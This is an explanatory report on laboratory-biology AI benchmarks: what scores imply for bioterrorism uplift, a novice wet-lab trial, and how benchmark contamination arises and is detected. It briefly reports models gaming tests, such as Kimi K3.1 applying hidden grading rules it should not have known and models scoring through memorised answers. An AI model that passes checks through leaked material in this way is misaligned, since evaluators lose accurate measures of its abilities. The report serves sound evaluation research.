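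The method is still usable. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that the simple models fit AI benchmark data well, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found little benefit in more complicated ones. For laboratory biology, it is safer to use the method to sort items roughly into spent, live and suspect than to rely on their exact order.

### Low scores and high scores

A model's score matters less for judging danger than what else an attacker would need. Making a biological weapon would take many skills. Ho and Berg regard a low score as reassuring, because a model that can't find the fault in an ordinary protocol probably can't coach an amateur through a difficult one. A high score removes only one obstacle. The amateur would still need equipment, practical laboratory skill and a way to deal with problems the question writers didn't anticipate. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and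 the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly describes the marked rise in biology scores as having unclear implications for actual risk.

An example with invented numbers shows the asymmetry. Suppose a safety team initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would really help an amateur. A helpful model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, but half of all unhelpful models would pass it too. The team's estimate should drop to about 2% if the model fails, but rise only to 32% if it passes.

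The ambiguity depends on how easily an unhelpful model can pass. Suppose a harder, more practical test lets through 80% of helpful models and only 20% of the others. A pass now raises the estimated probability that a model is helpful from 20% to 50%. Ho and Berg make an argument of this kind against the most confident sceptics, who hold that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that nobody can put into words. Part of that knowledge is physical and comes only from doing the work, so a written test can't measure it. But part of it is judgement gained from experience, such as knowing which of five possible causes to suspect first, and a good troubleshooting question can test that. Anyone who expected models to fail for lack of this judgement should therefore become somewhat less confident when a model passes.

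Ho and Berg gave the Virology Capabilities Test more weight than LAB-Bench or WMDP for this reason, though they were wary of concluding from any test in that format that a model would give real help. They did not think the evidence was strong enough to show that models could enable amateurs to do harm. They still considered Anthropic largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer rule out that danger.

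A low score is reassuring only if the testers gave the model the tools a real user would have and the model performed as well as it could.

### A trial at the bench

Ho and Berg thought settling the matter would probably take experiments with people in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran one in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The researchers had chosen the models for their scores on ProtocolQA, cloning questions and the Virology Capabilities Test, and had access to them without the usual safety filters.

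The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks that modelled the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and making virus particles. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it, so the models' high test scores had not translated into a visible advantage for the people using them.

This result is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but hardly anyone in either group finished. A task that nearly everyone fails has the same statistical weakness as an item that nearly everyone passes. At a success rate of 6%, *P*(1 − *P*) is less than a quarter of its value at 50%. If AI help had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

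The easier tasks and the intermediate steps were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Across all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

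How novices use the models probably explains part of the gap between test scores and bench results. Experts write the benchmark questions, and they know the right terms and which details matter. A novice has to frame the question and notice when the answer is bad. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

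The same loss appears in tests that involve no bench work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems with the help of language models. Hindustan Times reports that these novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. That is above the experts' 22%, but the latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the difference.

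In the trial, the models frequently recommended wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly, even though Justen had found that several models matched or beat the expert baseline on CloningScenarios. People with AI help made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video better shows what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile.

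The cell culture result also counts against the sceptics' view of tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive through repeated transfers with no teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Written tests are least able to measure this obstacle, and it may be smaller than many people assumed, at least for this skill. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

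## How protocols and test questions reach a model

Test material can reach a model by three routes. Source leakage means the paper or protocol behind an item was in the model's training data. Item leakage means the question or its answer was in the training data. Test-time leakage means a model with web access finds the source or the answer during the test.

### Where the protocols come from

Most protocol tests draw on the same few collections. Researchers post their step-by-step procedures on the website protocols.io. Bio-protocol and Nature Protocols are methods journals, and JoVE publishes methods with video. STAR Methods is the structured methods section that the publisher Cell Press introduced for its research articles in 2016. Laurent and colleagues took protocols for LABBench2 from protocols.io and STAR Methods, and also let their question writers submit their own procedures, some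 unpublished. *BioPRM* (October 2026), a study of error detection, also took protocols from protocols.io and other collections, and planted errors in them.

For *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,933 protocols from six sources and sorted them by whether the terms of use allowed republishing questions based on the text.

| Source | Protocols | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| protocols.io | 9,585 | Public licence |
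| JoVE | 8,947 | Restricted |
| Bio-protocol | 4,159 | Public licence |
| Nature Protocols | 2,829 | Restricted |
| Protocol Exchange | 1,242 | Public licence |
| Morimoto Lab | 170 | Restricted |

More than half of the protocols carry a public licence. Liu and colleagues planned to release the questions based on these under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they credit the source. They kept the questions based on restricted protocols for their own tests.

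A protocol can end up in training data whatever its licence. AI developers collect web pages with programs called crawlers, which can copy any page that opens without a login. A site's owner can post a file listing pages that crawlers should not copy, but developers can ignore it. A paywall is a better barrier, although authors often put free copies of their papers on university websites and AI companies can buy access. Developers rarely publish a list of the pages they used, so outsiders usually can't check whether a particular protocol was included. It is safest to assume that most large models were trained on any protocol that has been on protocols.io for years.

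### The comparison shortcut

In the invented PCR question, the writer changed the annealing temperature from 58 °C to 72 °C. A biologist who has never seen the original protocol has to work backwards from the failed result to the step that caused it.

A model that has memorized the original protocol can find the altered step without working out why the experiment failed. If the question gives 72 °C where the original gives 58 °C, the model can identify the step from that difference alone. It could do so even if the question left out the failed result or the change made no difference to the experiment. Asking for an explanation doesn't reliably expose the shortcut, because the model can add a textbook sentence about primers and heat once it has identified the step.

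Remembering the altered step raises weak models' scores most. Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of the items by reasoning and, independently, remembers the altered step in a share *r* of them. Its score is *s* + *r*(1 − *s*), so memory adds *r*(1 − *s*). If *r* is 30%, a model that can solve 40% of the items by reasoning scores 58%, and one that can solve 90% scores 93%. Memory adds 18 points to the first score and 3 to the second, which narrows the gap between the models from 50 points to 35.

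It is hard to tell how often models do this. Liu and colleagues asked models to explain the errors they found and had a model grader compare each explanation with a reference. They concluded that models often reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The grader agreed with human experts on 94% of 200 sampled cases, so grading errors probably don't explain the finding. Models would produce this pattern if they recognised a changed step without understanding it, but also if they guessed.

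In BioPRM, by contrast, the 2026 model GPT-6-luna flagged 75% of the protocols that contained a planted error but also 43% of those that did not. GLM-5.3-flash flagged 45% and 12%, respectively. A model that remembered the originals well would not have flagged the sound protocols, so GPT-6-luna can't have relied mainly on memory, though memory may have helped with the best-known procedures.

### BioLP-bench

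Igor Ivanov released BioLP-bench in 2024. Each item is a published protocol, altered to include harmless changes and one critical mistake that would make the experiment fail. The model has to find the critical mistake. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a programming model from Meta, the benchmark spans 11 techniques, including PCR and DNA sequencing. The model answers in free text, and a model grader scores the answer.

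The harmless changes make it harder to find the error by comparing the protocol with a memorized original. A BioLP-style version of the PCR item might anneal at 72 °C, double every volume, spin the tube for ten seconds instead of five, and store the finished product at 4 °C instead of 10 °C. A model that remembered the original perfectly would find four differences and still have to decide which one ruins the experiment. Picking one of the four at random would be right a quarter of the time, which is much better than picking at random from a protocol of 20 steps, so remembering the original still helps.

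Human experts scored 38.4% on BioLP-bench, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The table combines the scores that Ivanov, Meta and xAI reported, with ProtocolQA scores for comparison where available.

| | BioLP-bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 7.1% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.5% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9% | – |
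| GPT-4o | 17% | 53% |
| Code World Model | 17.7% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | – |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 76% |

Grok 4 outscored the experts about a year after the benchmark's release. The version in xAI's consumer apps also outscored them, with 44%. xAI called this superhuman performance at identifying problems in protocols. Some of Grok 4's lead could come from remembering the original protocols, but the score alone can't show how much. The lower scores are more informative. All of these models probably trained on large amounts of public web text, yet most found the mistake less than a fifth of the time, so exposure to published protocols is not enough for a model to answer reliably.

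Later progress on BioLP-bench is hard to follow. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a ProtocolQA score of 79% but no BioLP-bench score.

Ivanov noticed that models' relative scores differ between the two tests. GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BioLP-bench, but only five points higher on ProtocolQA. He took this as a sign that the tests may not measure what people think they do, and added that nobody knew the cause. Chance may explain part of the difference, because ProtocolQA has only 108 public questions and the true gap there could be well over ten points. Format probably matters too, since ProtocolQA describes the failed result and offers a list of answers. The two models may also remember different protocols.

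### BioProBench

BioProBench is much larger, with 556,171 task instances that Liu and colleagues made from their 26,933 protocols, about 21 for each protocol. The tasks ask a model to answer questions about a protocol, put shuffled steps back in order, correct errors, write a protocol, or explain its reasoning. Language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote much of the material. For the error items, DeepSeek-V3 changed a reagent, a parameter or an operation in a step, and the team paired each altered step with a correct one. After automatic checks, biologists with PhDs reviewed a random 10% of the instances.

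The team released this material for training as well as testing. Developers can train a model on the raw protocols or let it search them, train it on the task instances, and then test it on about 1,000 held-out examples per task. This is the intended use of BioProBench, but the resulting test score must be interpreted carefully. If the training and test sets were split item by item, a protocol behind a test item would typically have about 20 other instances in the training set. One of them might be the correct version of a step altered in the test. The model would then be answering new questions about familiar protocols, which is easier than diagnosing an unfamiliar one.

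Training on material from one benchmark can cause source leakage for another, even if no questions are copied. For example, training on BioProBench exposes a model to thousands of procedures from protocols.io, and LABBench2 and BioPRM also use protocols from that site.

The early scores left plenty of room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 models on the question-answering task, got about 70% of those items right and reached an F1 of about 65% on error correction. F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of errors it catches. It is lenient when half the steps contain an error, because a model that flags every step gets 67%. In the BioPRM tests, one medical model flagged nearly every protocol, sound or not, and got an F1 of 66%, slightly above GPT-6-luna's.

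Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives some idea of how much access to the original protocols helps. Their system, ProAgent, searches the BioProBench protocols before it answers. Its F1 on BioProBench's error items was 81.9%, compared with 59.3% for the model without search. Unless the team had removed the originals of the test items from the collection, ProAgent could look up the unaltered step and compare it with the one in the question. On 108 LAB-Bench protocol questions, the same kind of search raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%, or about four questions.

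The contrast suggests that much of the larger gain came from finding the protocol behind the question. It isn't proof, because the two tests use different measures and BioProBench's questions may be worded more like the collection. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the procedural knowledge in the protocols and describe the LAB-Bench result as evidence that this knowledge transfers.

They did test for memorisation on the question-answering task. When they changed the numbers in each question's protocol text, the models' performance stayed stable, which suggests that the models were using the text rather than recalling the original. This check suits questions whose answer is in the text. It reveals little about memorisation on the error items, where the text contains a wrong value and a model could spot it by remembering the right one.

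### How a question travels

A public benchmark has to include its answer key so that others can score models with it. FutureHouse posted the public part of LAB-Bench on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and on GitHub, where programmers share code. More copies appear when researchers add the questions to their own test software and upload results files that contain each question, its answer and a model's response. Papers also print sample questions, and blog posts discuss them.

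Some benchmarks also have new versions, such as OpenAI's free-text version of ProtocolQA. Laurent and colleagues reworded some LitQA2 questions for LABBench2, so a model that had memorised the older questions might recognise the newer ones. LABBench2 is also on Hugging Face.

Some questions may reach a developer without passing through the public web. xAI lists data from users or contractors among the training material for Grok 4. A biologist who pastes test questions into a chatbot may be giving them to its developer, and a contractor who has to write practice problems may borrow from a public benchmark. Benchmark makers also share held-out questions with a company when they send them to its servers to test its model. The company's terms determine whether it may train on them.

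Memorised answers can raise a score on any kind of item, including free-text ones, and in principle a model could memorise the whole answer key. But models often retain little from a single exposure and remember text much better after many, so a question copied across ten websites is a greater risk than one in a single file. xAI removes duplicates from its training data, which should reduce this risk. Its Grok 4 model card also mentions filtering for quality and safety, but not removing test questions.

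On a small benchmark, a few leaked answers can look like real progress. Grok 4 scored 45% on CloningScenarios and Grok 4.20 scored 67%. If xAI used the 33 public questions, the improvement amounts to about seven more correct answers. Memorising seven answers would have produced the same rise, but the published results don't show that Grok 4.20 had memorised any. The extra training xAI gave it to improve specific knowledge and skills could also explain the rise.

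### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in their test files, usually next to a request not to train on the contents. Because the code appears nowhere else, a developer can search the training data for it and delete every document that contains it. If the file with the PCR item carries a canary, the developer can find that file with one search and delete the question and its answer together.

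This works only if the developer runs the search and the code is still attached to the question, and the code is easily lost. Someone who converts the dataset to another format may drop the column that holds it, and someone who quotes the PCR item in a blog post will probably copy only the question. Developers also cut long files into pieces before training, and if they filter after cutting, they delete the piece with the code and keep the others.

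The canary also fails when a question is rewritten. A translation of the PCR item, or a version with the annealing step at 74 °C, would still teach a model the answer but would have no marker. The same is true of practice problems that a language model generates from the originals.

A canary doesn't prevent source leakage, because the original protocol was online long before anyone wrote a question about it. Benchmark makers can't add a canary to someone else's page on protocols.io, and the page's authors presumably want people to find it.

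Researchers can also test for contamination by asking a model to complete the canary string. A model that completes it has almost certainly seen it in training, though perhaps on a page that quoted the string without the questions. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't seen the questions, since a model can retain the gist of a question but not a random string. Better checks compare scores on public questions with scores on held-out or rewritten ones.

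### Looking up the answer during the test

Many developers now test models with web search and the ability to run code, so a model can look up answers it hasn't memorized. To answer the PCR item, a model could search for a distinctive sentence from the protocol, open the original and read 58 °C. The same search might lead to the benchmark's files, including the answer key.

A model trained before a benchmark appeared is safe from item leakage but not from test-time leakage. The risk of test-time leakage grows as people post more copies and discussions of the questions. For planted errors, ProAgent's 23-point gain is a rough guide to how much search could raise a score when the model can find the original protocol.

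Testers can block a model's access to particular websites. Blocking Hugging Face and GitHub cuts off the most obvious copies of the answer key, and blocking protocols.io cuts off many of the original protocols. Some of this material will still be accessible, because search engines show extracts from pages and archives keep old versions. Blocking also makes the test less realistic, since a biologist with a failed PCR might well start by looking on protocols.io.

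A closed-book run, in which the model has no web access, prevents test-time leakage but doesn't address material already in the training data. It also underestimates what the model can do for someone who uses it with search on. Running the test with and without web access gives more information, especially if the testers record which pages the model opened. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right without the web and 85 with it. If the record shows that it opened the original protocol for 15 of the 25 items it gained, at most 10 of the extra correct answers came from other research.

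### When knowing the source is part of the skill

Source leakage is not obviously a fault. A good laboratory assistant should know the published protocols, as an experienced technician does. Users can open the original anyway, and if the model uses a memorized protocol to detect a mistyped temperature, the user's PCR works just as well.

Memorizing the published protocol wouldn't help a model with a variation on the PCR case. A student follows the protocol exactly, at 58 °C, but uses new primers that stay attached up to about 70 °C. The PCR produces the right piece of DNA along with several wrong ones, because at 58 °C these primers also stick to places that match them only partly. Comparing the student's protocol with the original reveals no difference, so the model has to reason about annealing to suggest a higher temperature. Researchers constantly adapt protocols in this way, so a test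 score inflated by memory would overstate how useful the model is to them.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem by building tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. Knowing the published version is legitimate preparation, because the answer lies in what the scientist did differently. After using ProtocolQA, which its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes as focused on "well-known published procedures", OpenAI commissioned a troubleshooting test based on protocols that are not public.

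Retrieval tests are meant to measure whether a model can find a source. Laurent and colleagues chose obscure database entries for LABBench2 so that models would have to look them up. A model that answers from memory may be right, but it hasn't shown that it can use the database.

| What the score should show | Model remembers the source | Model finds the source during the test |
|---|---|---|
| It can help with standard published procedures | Part of the skill | Part of the skill |
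| It can diagnose a fault in an unfamiliar protocol | Flaw | Flaw |
| It can adapt a published protocol to a new experiment | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| It can find information in papers or databases | Flaw | The skill itself |

Memorising the question and its answer is a flaw in every row, since no real user has an answer key.

Leakage generally raises scores, so in safety testing it is another reason to doubt a high score but not a low one. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker facing a ProtocolQA problem can open the correct public protocol, which implies that a model that has merely memorized the protocol adds little. This argument is strongest for a person who knows which protocol to open and how closely their own work has followed it. A novice may know neither, and a model could then save them time by reproducing the right procedure, even if it has only memorized it.

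## Checking for contamination with held-out and rewritten questions

If a model has memorised 30% of a benchmark's items and gets 60% of the rest right by reasoning, it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%, which is 12 points higher than its score on the items it hasn't memorised. Researchers can check for this inflation by testing the model on questions it can't have memorised, or by looking for the test material in the training data and in the model's output.

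### Public against held-out scores

The benchmark's makers run the model on the public and held-out items under identical conditions and compare the scores. If only the public items leaked, the model above would score 72% on them and 60% on the held-out items.

A clean model can also show a gap by chance. If it can solve a share *p* of the items, a gap of up to about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)) is unremarkable, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of public and held-out items. LAB-Bench has 1,967 public questions and 490 held-out ones. Rodriques counted 41 cloning questions in all, so eight are private. The table assumes that FutureHouse held back a fifth of the questions in each of the other categories.

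| | Public | Held-out | Gap that chance could explain at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 1,967 | 490 | 4 points |
| SeqQA | 600 | about 150 | 7 points |
| DbQA | 520 | about 130 | 8 points |
| FigQA | 181 | about 45 | 13 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | about 27 | 17 points |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | 8 | 31 points |

A 12-point gap would be clear on the whole benchmark, but on ProtocolQA alone it would usually be indistinguishable from chance. Running the model several times hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 27 private questions. The check also becomes less sensitive as models improve, because memorized answers add little to a score that is already high.

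A real gap between public and held-out scores may mean only that the held-out questions are harder. Models trained before July 2024 can't have seen either part of LAB-Bench, so their gap estimates this difference in difficulty. If such a model scores 50% on the public part and 46% on the held-out part, subtracting those four points reduces a newer model's 12-point gap to about eight.

With results from many models, researchers can also look for one that does unusually well on the public part compared with the private part. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, does this for 47 model configurations. Ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out. A leak that helped all 47 equally could still go unnoticed, because the public items would look easier.

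Equal scores on public and held-out items don't rule out source leakage either. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedies fail against it, and argues that a held-out set protects only against leaks of the items themselves. It calls a private test built on published evidence "contaminated upon creation". If a model remembers the original protocols behind 30% of the items in each set, it scores 72% on both.

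### Rewording and reordering

Outsiders without a held-out set can reword the public questions while keeping the biology and the correct answer the same. They then compare the model's scores on the two versions.

The simplest change is to shuffle the answer options. Suppose a model scores 72% on a four-option test, but has memorised only the letter of the correct answer for 30% of the items. After a random shuffle, the memorised letter is right a quarter of the time, and the score falls to 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 49.5%. If the model has memorised the text of those answers instead, the score stays at 72%. A large drop is therefore good evidence of memorised letters, but an unchanged score is only weak evidence against memorisation.

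Full rewording has a similar weakness. In *CleanScore* (2026), researchers deliberately exposed models to test questions. About 20 points of the resulting score gain remained after the question and all four options were rewritten. One model had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked items but still scored slightly worse on the original wording than on the new one. Comparing only those two scores would have led to the conclusion that the model was uncontaminated.

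Rewriting can also change a question's difficulty. Researchers can measure this effect by rewriting some private items in the same way. Suppose a model loses ten points when they reword the public items and three when they reword the private ones. About seven points of the public drop then come from familiarity with the original wording. This estimate excludes any memorized content that still helps the model after the rewrite.

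When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it tried rewording questions from CharXiv, a test about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had found most of the CharXiv questions and answers in its training data, so its staff wrote 100 altered versions, according to the *Benchmark Contamination* page in the notes on the model's system card. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions, according to *Section 6*, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation had little effect. With 100 items, the second score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a small effect could be hidden. The *CleanScore* experiments also suggest that memory might have helped with both versions. Anthropic could not write variants of equal difficulty for MMMU-Pro, another picture-based test, and left the results out of the card.

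A stronger version of the check changes the right answer. In the invented PCR item, the writer could give the student new primers that need 65 °C, set the annealing step correctly to 65 °C, and put the fault in the extension step. A model that had memorised the question would still identify the annealing step as the fault. A model that remembered only the original protocol might make the same mistake, because 65 °C differs from the published 58 °C. This version can expose source leakage as well as item leakage, although a weak model could also give the wrong answer through poor reasoning.

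*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, on programming tasks with grading rules that aren't in the instructions. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated such rules as if they were in its instructions. When researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, the model kept applying the old rule. Testers could look for the same behaviour in biology tasks graded by rubric, where a model might meet a criterion that nothing in the question called for.

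### Taking away the protocol or the figure

Another check is to remove the material a question depends on, such as the protocol in a ProtocolQA item or the image in a FigQA item, and leave the rest of the item unchanged. A model that still does well must be getting its answers from something other than the missing material.

A model can also answer correctly without the source by drawing on general knowledge. For example, a biologist who reads that a PCR gave no product, and that one of the options is to lower the annealing temperature, can make a good guess without the protocol. Evaluators should therefore compare the model's score without the source with that of experts, or of a model older than the benchmark, under the same conditions. Rodriques reported that in July 2024 all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near chance on FigQA even with the figures, so the wording can't have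 helped them much. If a model released since then scored well above chance without the figures, leakage would be a plausible explanation.

When the EMBL team ran GPT-5.4 on LitQA2 without access to the papers, the model answered 16 of the 91 free-text questions correctly. It attempted every question, so some of the 16 may be lucky guesses, and memory of the papers or the answer key can explain correct answers to at most about one question in six. But the EMBL team had removed the answer options, and a model that had memorised the multiple-choice version might need the options to recall the answer. Running the original version without the papers would test this.

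LABBench2 offers similar evidence. Laurent and colleagues tested models with and without web search and code execution, although they did not present this as a contamination check. The tools substantially raised scores on questions about papers, patents and clinical trials that the model had to find itself. If the models had already memorised most of the answers, search would have added little.

### Questions dated after the training cut-off

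A model can't have trained on a paper that appeared after its training data ends, so researchers can compare its score on questions from newer papers with its score on questions from older ones. They need to know each model's cut-off date, and asking the model is unreliable. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports three different answers from a DeepSeek model: July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. The study instead used a list of cut-off dates fixed before testing. It added a 30-day buffer to the latest cut-off among its models, 31 January 2026, which gave 2 March. One part of its test contains only problems from after that day, and another part follows a different rule against leakage.

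Each new model with a later training cut-off makes some of these questions unusable. *Natural-Language-Guided Generator-Agnostic Shortlisting for Protein Binder Design* (2026), a study of methods for choosing designed proteins to test, used ten held-out protein targets. The laboratory results for all ten came out after the October 2023 cut-off of one GPT-4o version, but only three came out after the August 2025 cut-off of GPT-5.4. Three targets are too few to tell whether a model does worse on new material.

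*AssayBench* (2026) asks models to predict the results of genetic screens, experiments that alter many genes to see which ones matter. Its main test set contains 334 entries from screens published after 2021. Its makers expected models to have trained on much of this literature, so they added a second set of 19 screens published after September 2025. The second set is much smaller but less likely to have appeared in training data, an advantage it will lose as models with later training cut-offs appear.

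A recent date does not guarantee new content. A protocol posted last month may be the same PCR procedure that a laboratory has used for ten years. *SoftGene* (2026) tested its system for labelling groups of genes with their functions on database releases from late 2025, after the documented cut-off of the model it used, but acknowledged that many of the underlying facts were older and could have been in the training data.

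The comparison also depends on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) found that scores on questions from the same source material could fall after the cut-off or hold steady, depending on the method. Scores did not drop after the cut-off when a language model had written the questions from papers known to be in the training data. A steady score across the cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. A drop is also ambiguous, because newer research may be harder.

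### Searching the training data

Developers can search their training data for the test questions, but outsiders can search only public data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large collections of text, cuts a question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word. It labels the question clean if fewer than 20% of the pieces occur in the collection, suspicious if 20% to just under 80% do, and dirty if 80% or more do.

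For error-insertion items, such a search is likely to match the source as well as the question. Suppose the PCR item contains a 100-word passage from a published protocol, with one number changed. A 50-character piece covers about eight words, so the passage yields about 92 overlapping pieces, of which about nine contain the changed number. The other 90% still match the original protocol, so the search marks the passage as dirty even though the question may never have leaked. Conversely, rewording the passage by changing every eighth word would alter every piece, and the search would mark it as clean.

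The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how Anthropic filtered benchmark material out of its training data. Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, so a blog post that quoted a single question would have passed this filter. For longer tests, it split both the documents and the test into runs of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and removed any document in which more than 40% of the runs matched. It also removed documents that contained known canary strings, and its staff then searched by hand for fragments of the tests.

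Despite these steps, reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed in the data along with official solutions and answers written by models. Anthropic noticed because Opus 4.5 gave a correct answer that did not follow from its working. The model reached the fraction 27903/32768 and had to add the numerator and denominator, which total 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer, 237.

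Training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score substantially. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which it brought a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. A search of the training data that finds no test questions therefore shows only that the data holds no close copies.

Images need a different kind of search. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that barely change when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Searching for the FigQA images this way would probably find many of them, because they come from published papers, but it would not show whether the model had also seen the questions.

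### Asking the model to recite

A canary test, in which the model has to complete the canary string, needs a rule for judging the output. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a fairness test for AI agents, sets out a rule in which a program first looks for an exact copy of the 28-character string. Since a model may recall the string with a small mistake, the program then looks for near copies by counting how many characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the string.

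AgentFairBench uses the same canary string in its public files and on its private items, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen only the public files. With a different string for each part, the makers could tell which one had leaked. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), four of the most widely used language-model benchmarks, including MMLU, have no canary string.

Testers can also ask a model to continue a question from its first half. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) deals with the false alarms and misses that such tests produce, and cites earlier work on models that complete a text word for word without explicit training on it. A model trained on many similar PCR protocols could easily predict the rest of a routine one without having seen it.

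*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a stricter test, which has produced some of the strongest evidence of contamination so far. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after answering. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers. The researchers counted an item only if the question, any options and the answer all matched and none of it had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of one version of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The other three models reproduced no complete item from either.

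The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This method overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On OpenBookQA the score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the items had not leaked, so ERNIE had answered about 97% of those correctly. Either the model was good at these questions anyway, or it had memorised more of them than it recited. The recalculated score is best read as a lower limit on what the model can do with the items it did not recite.

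None of the 20 benchmarks was a laboratory biology test, but the method could be run on LAB-Bench with an openly available base model. It is harder to use on commercial chatbots because users generally can't access the base model.

### What developers have checked in biology

There is little direct evidence on whether laboratory biology benchmarks are contaminated. FutureHouse does not appear to have published a comparison of LAB-Bench's public and held-out parts. Laurent and colleagues designed LABBench2 with leakage in mind but do not report measuring it.

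AI companies have concentrated their contamination checks on other tests. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists general knowledge, mathematics and programming tests among those it searched for, but no laboratory biology benchmark, although the same card reports FigQA scores. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined three benchmarks in detail, but not LAB-Bench, so the model's 89.0% on FigQA has no published contamination check of its own. Readers can't tell how much of that score, if any, to discount, though the lack of a check doesn't make it suspect.

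Liu and colleagues checked BioProBench for contamination by changing the numbers in the protocol text. Scores stayed stable, but the check covered only the question-answering task. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system for turning imperfect protocols into instructions that people and laboratory machines can carry out. It addresses a weakness in BioProBench by assigning all items derived from the same protocol to the same part of the data, so the 400 cases from which the system learns share no protocol with its test cases. This stops the system from learning about a test protocol during development, but it can't show whether the language model inside the system had already been trained on that protocol.

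Poor disclosure is common outside biology too. Angulo and colleagues had two outside reviewers examine 41 documents, some released by AI organisations and some research papers on testing. None of the documents addressed all five kinds of contamination in their scheme. The reviewers often disagreed about which kinds applied to a given document, so the detailed percentages are uncertain. Angulo and colleagues suggest publishing a short form with each score and accept "unknown" as a valid answer, which would at least show which tests somebody had checked.

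### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set becomes less secret each time its maintainers send the questions to a company's servers to test a model. The answer key stays private, but the company could have its own experts answer the questions.

Repeated testing can make a held-out set overstate accuracy even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and releases the one with the best held-out score. On 27 questions, chance typically moves each score by about 8 points. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will average about 92% on 27 questions and about 83% on 490. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but it grows with every round of testing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI, Meta and Google had tested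 multiple variants in ways that game the rankings on chatbot arenas, which are public sites where users compare models.

A benchmark's own developers can also make its held-out questions less reliable. FutureHouse develops both research agents and tests, and if it used held-out scores to choose between versions of an agent, those scores would gradually become less trustworthy.

New questions would restore the held-out set, but they are expensive. LAB-Bench's private questions date from the July 2024 release, so their sources have had more than two years to spread through the web and into training data.

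### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a private answer key for errors. Researchers were able to find errors in 6.5% of MMLU questions because the test was public. If LAB-Bench's held-out set had the same error rate, about 32 of its questions would be faulty, and only FutureHouse and its reviewers could find them.

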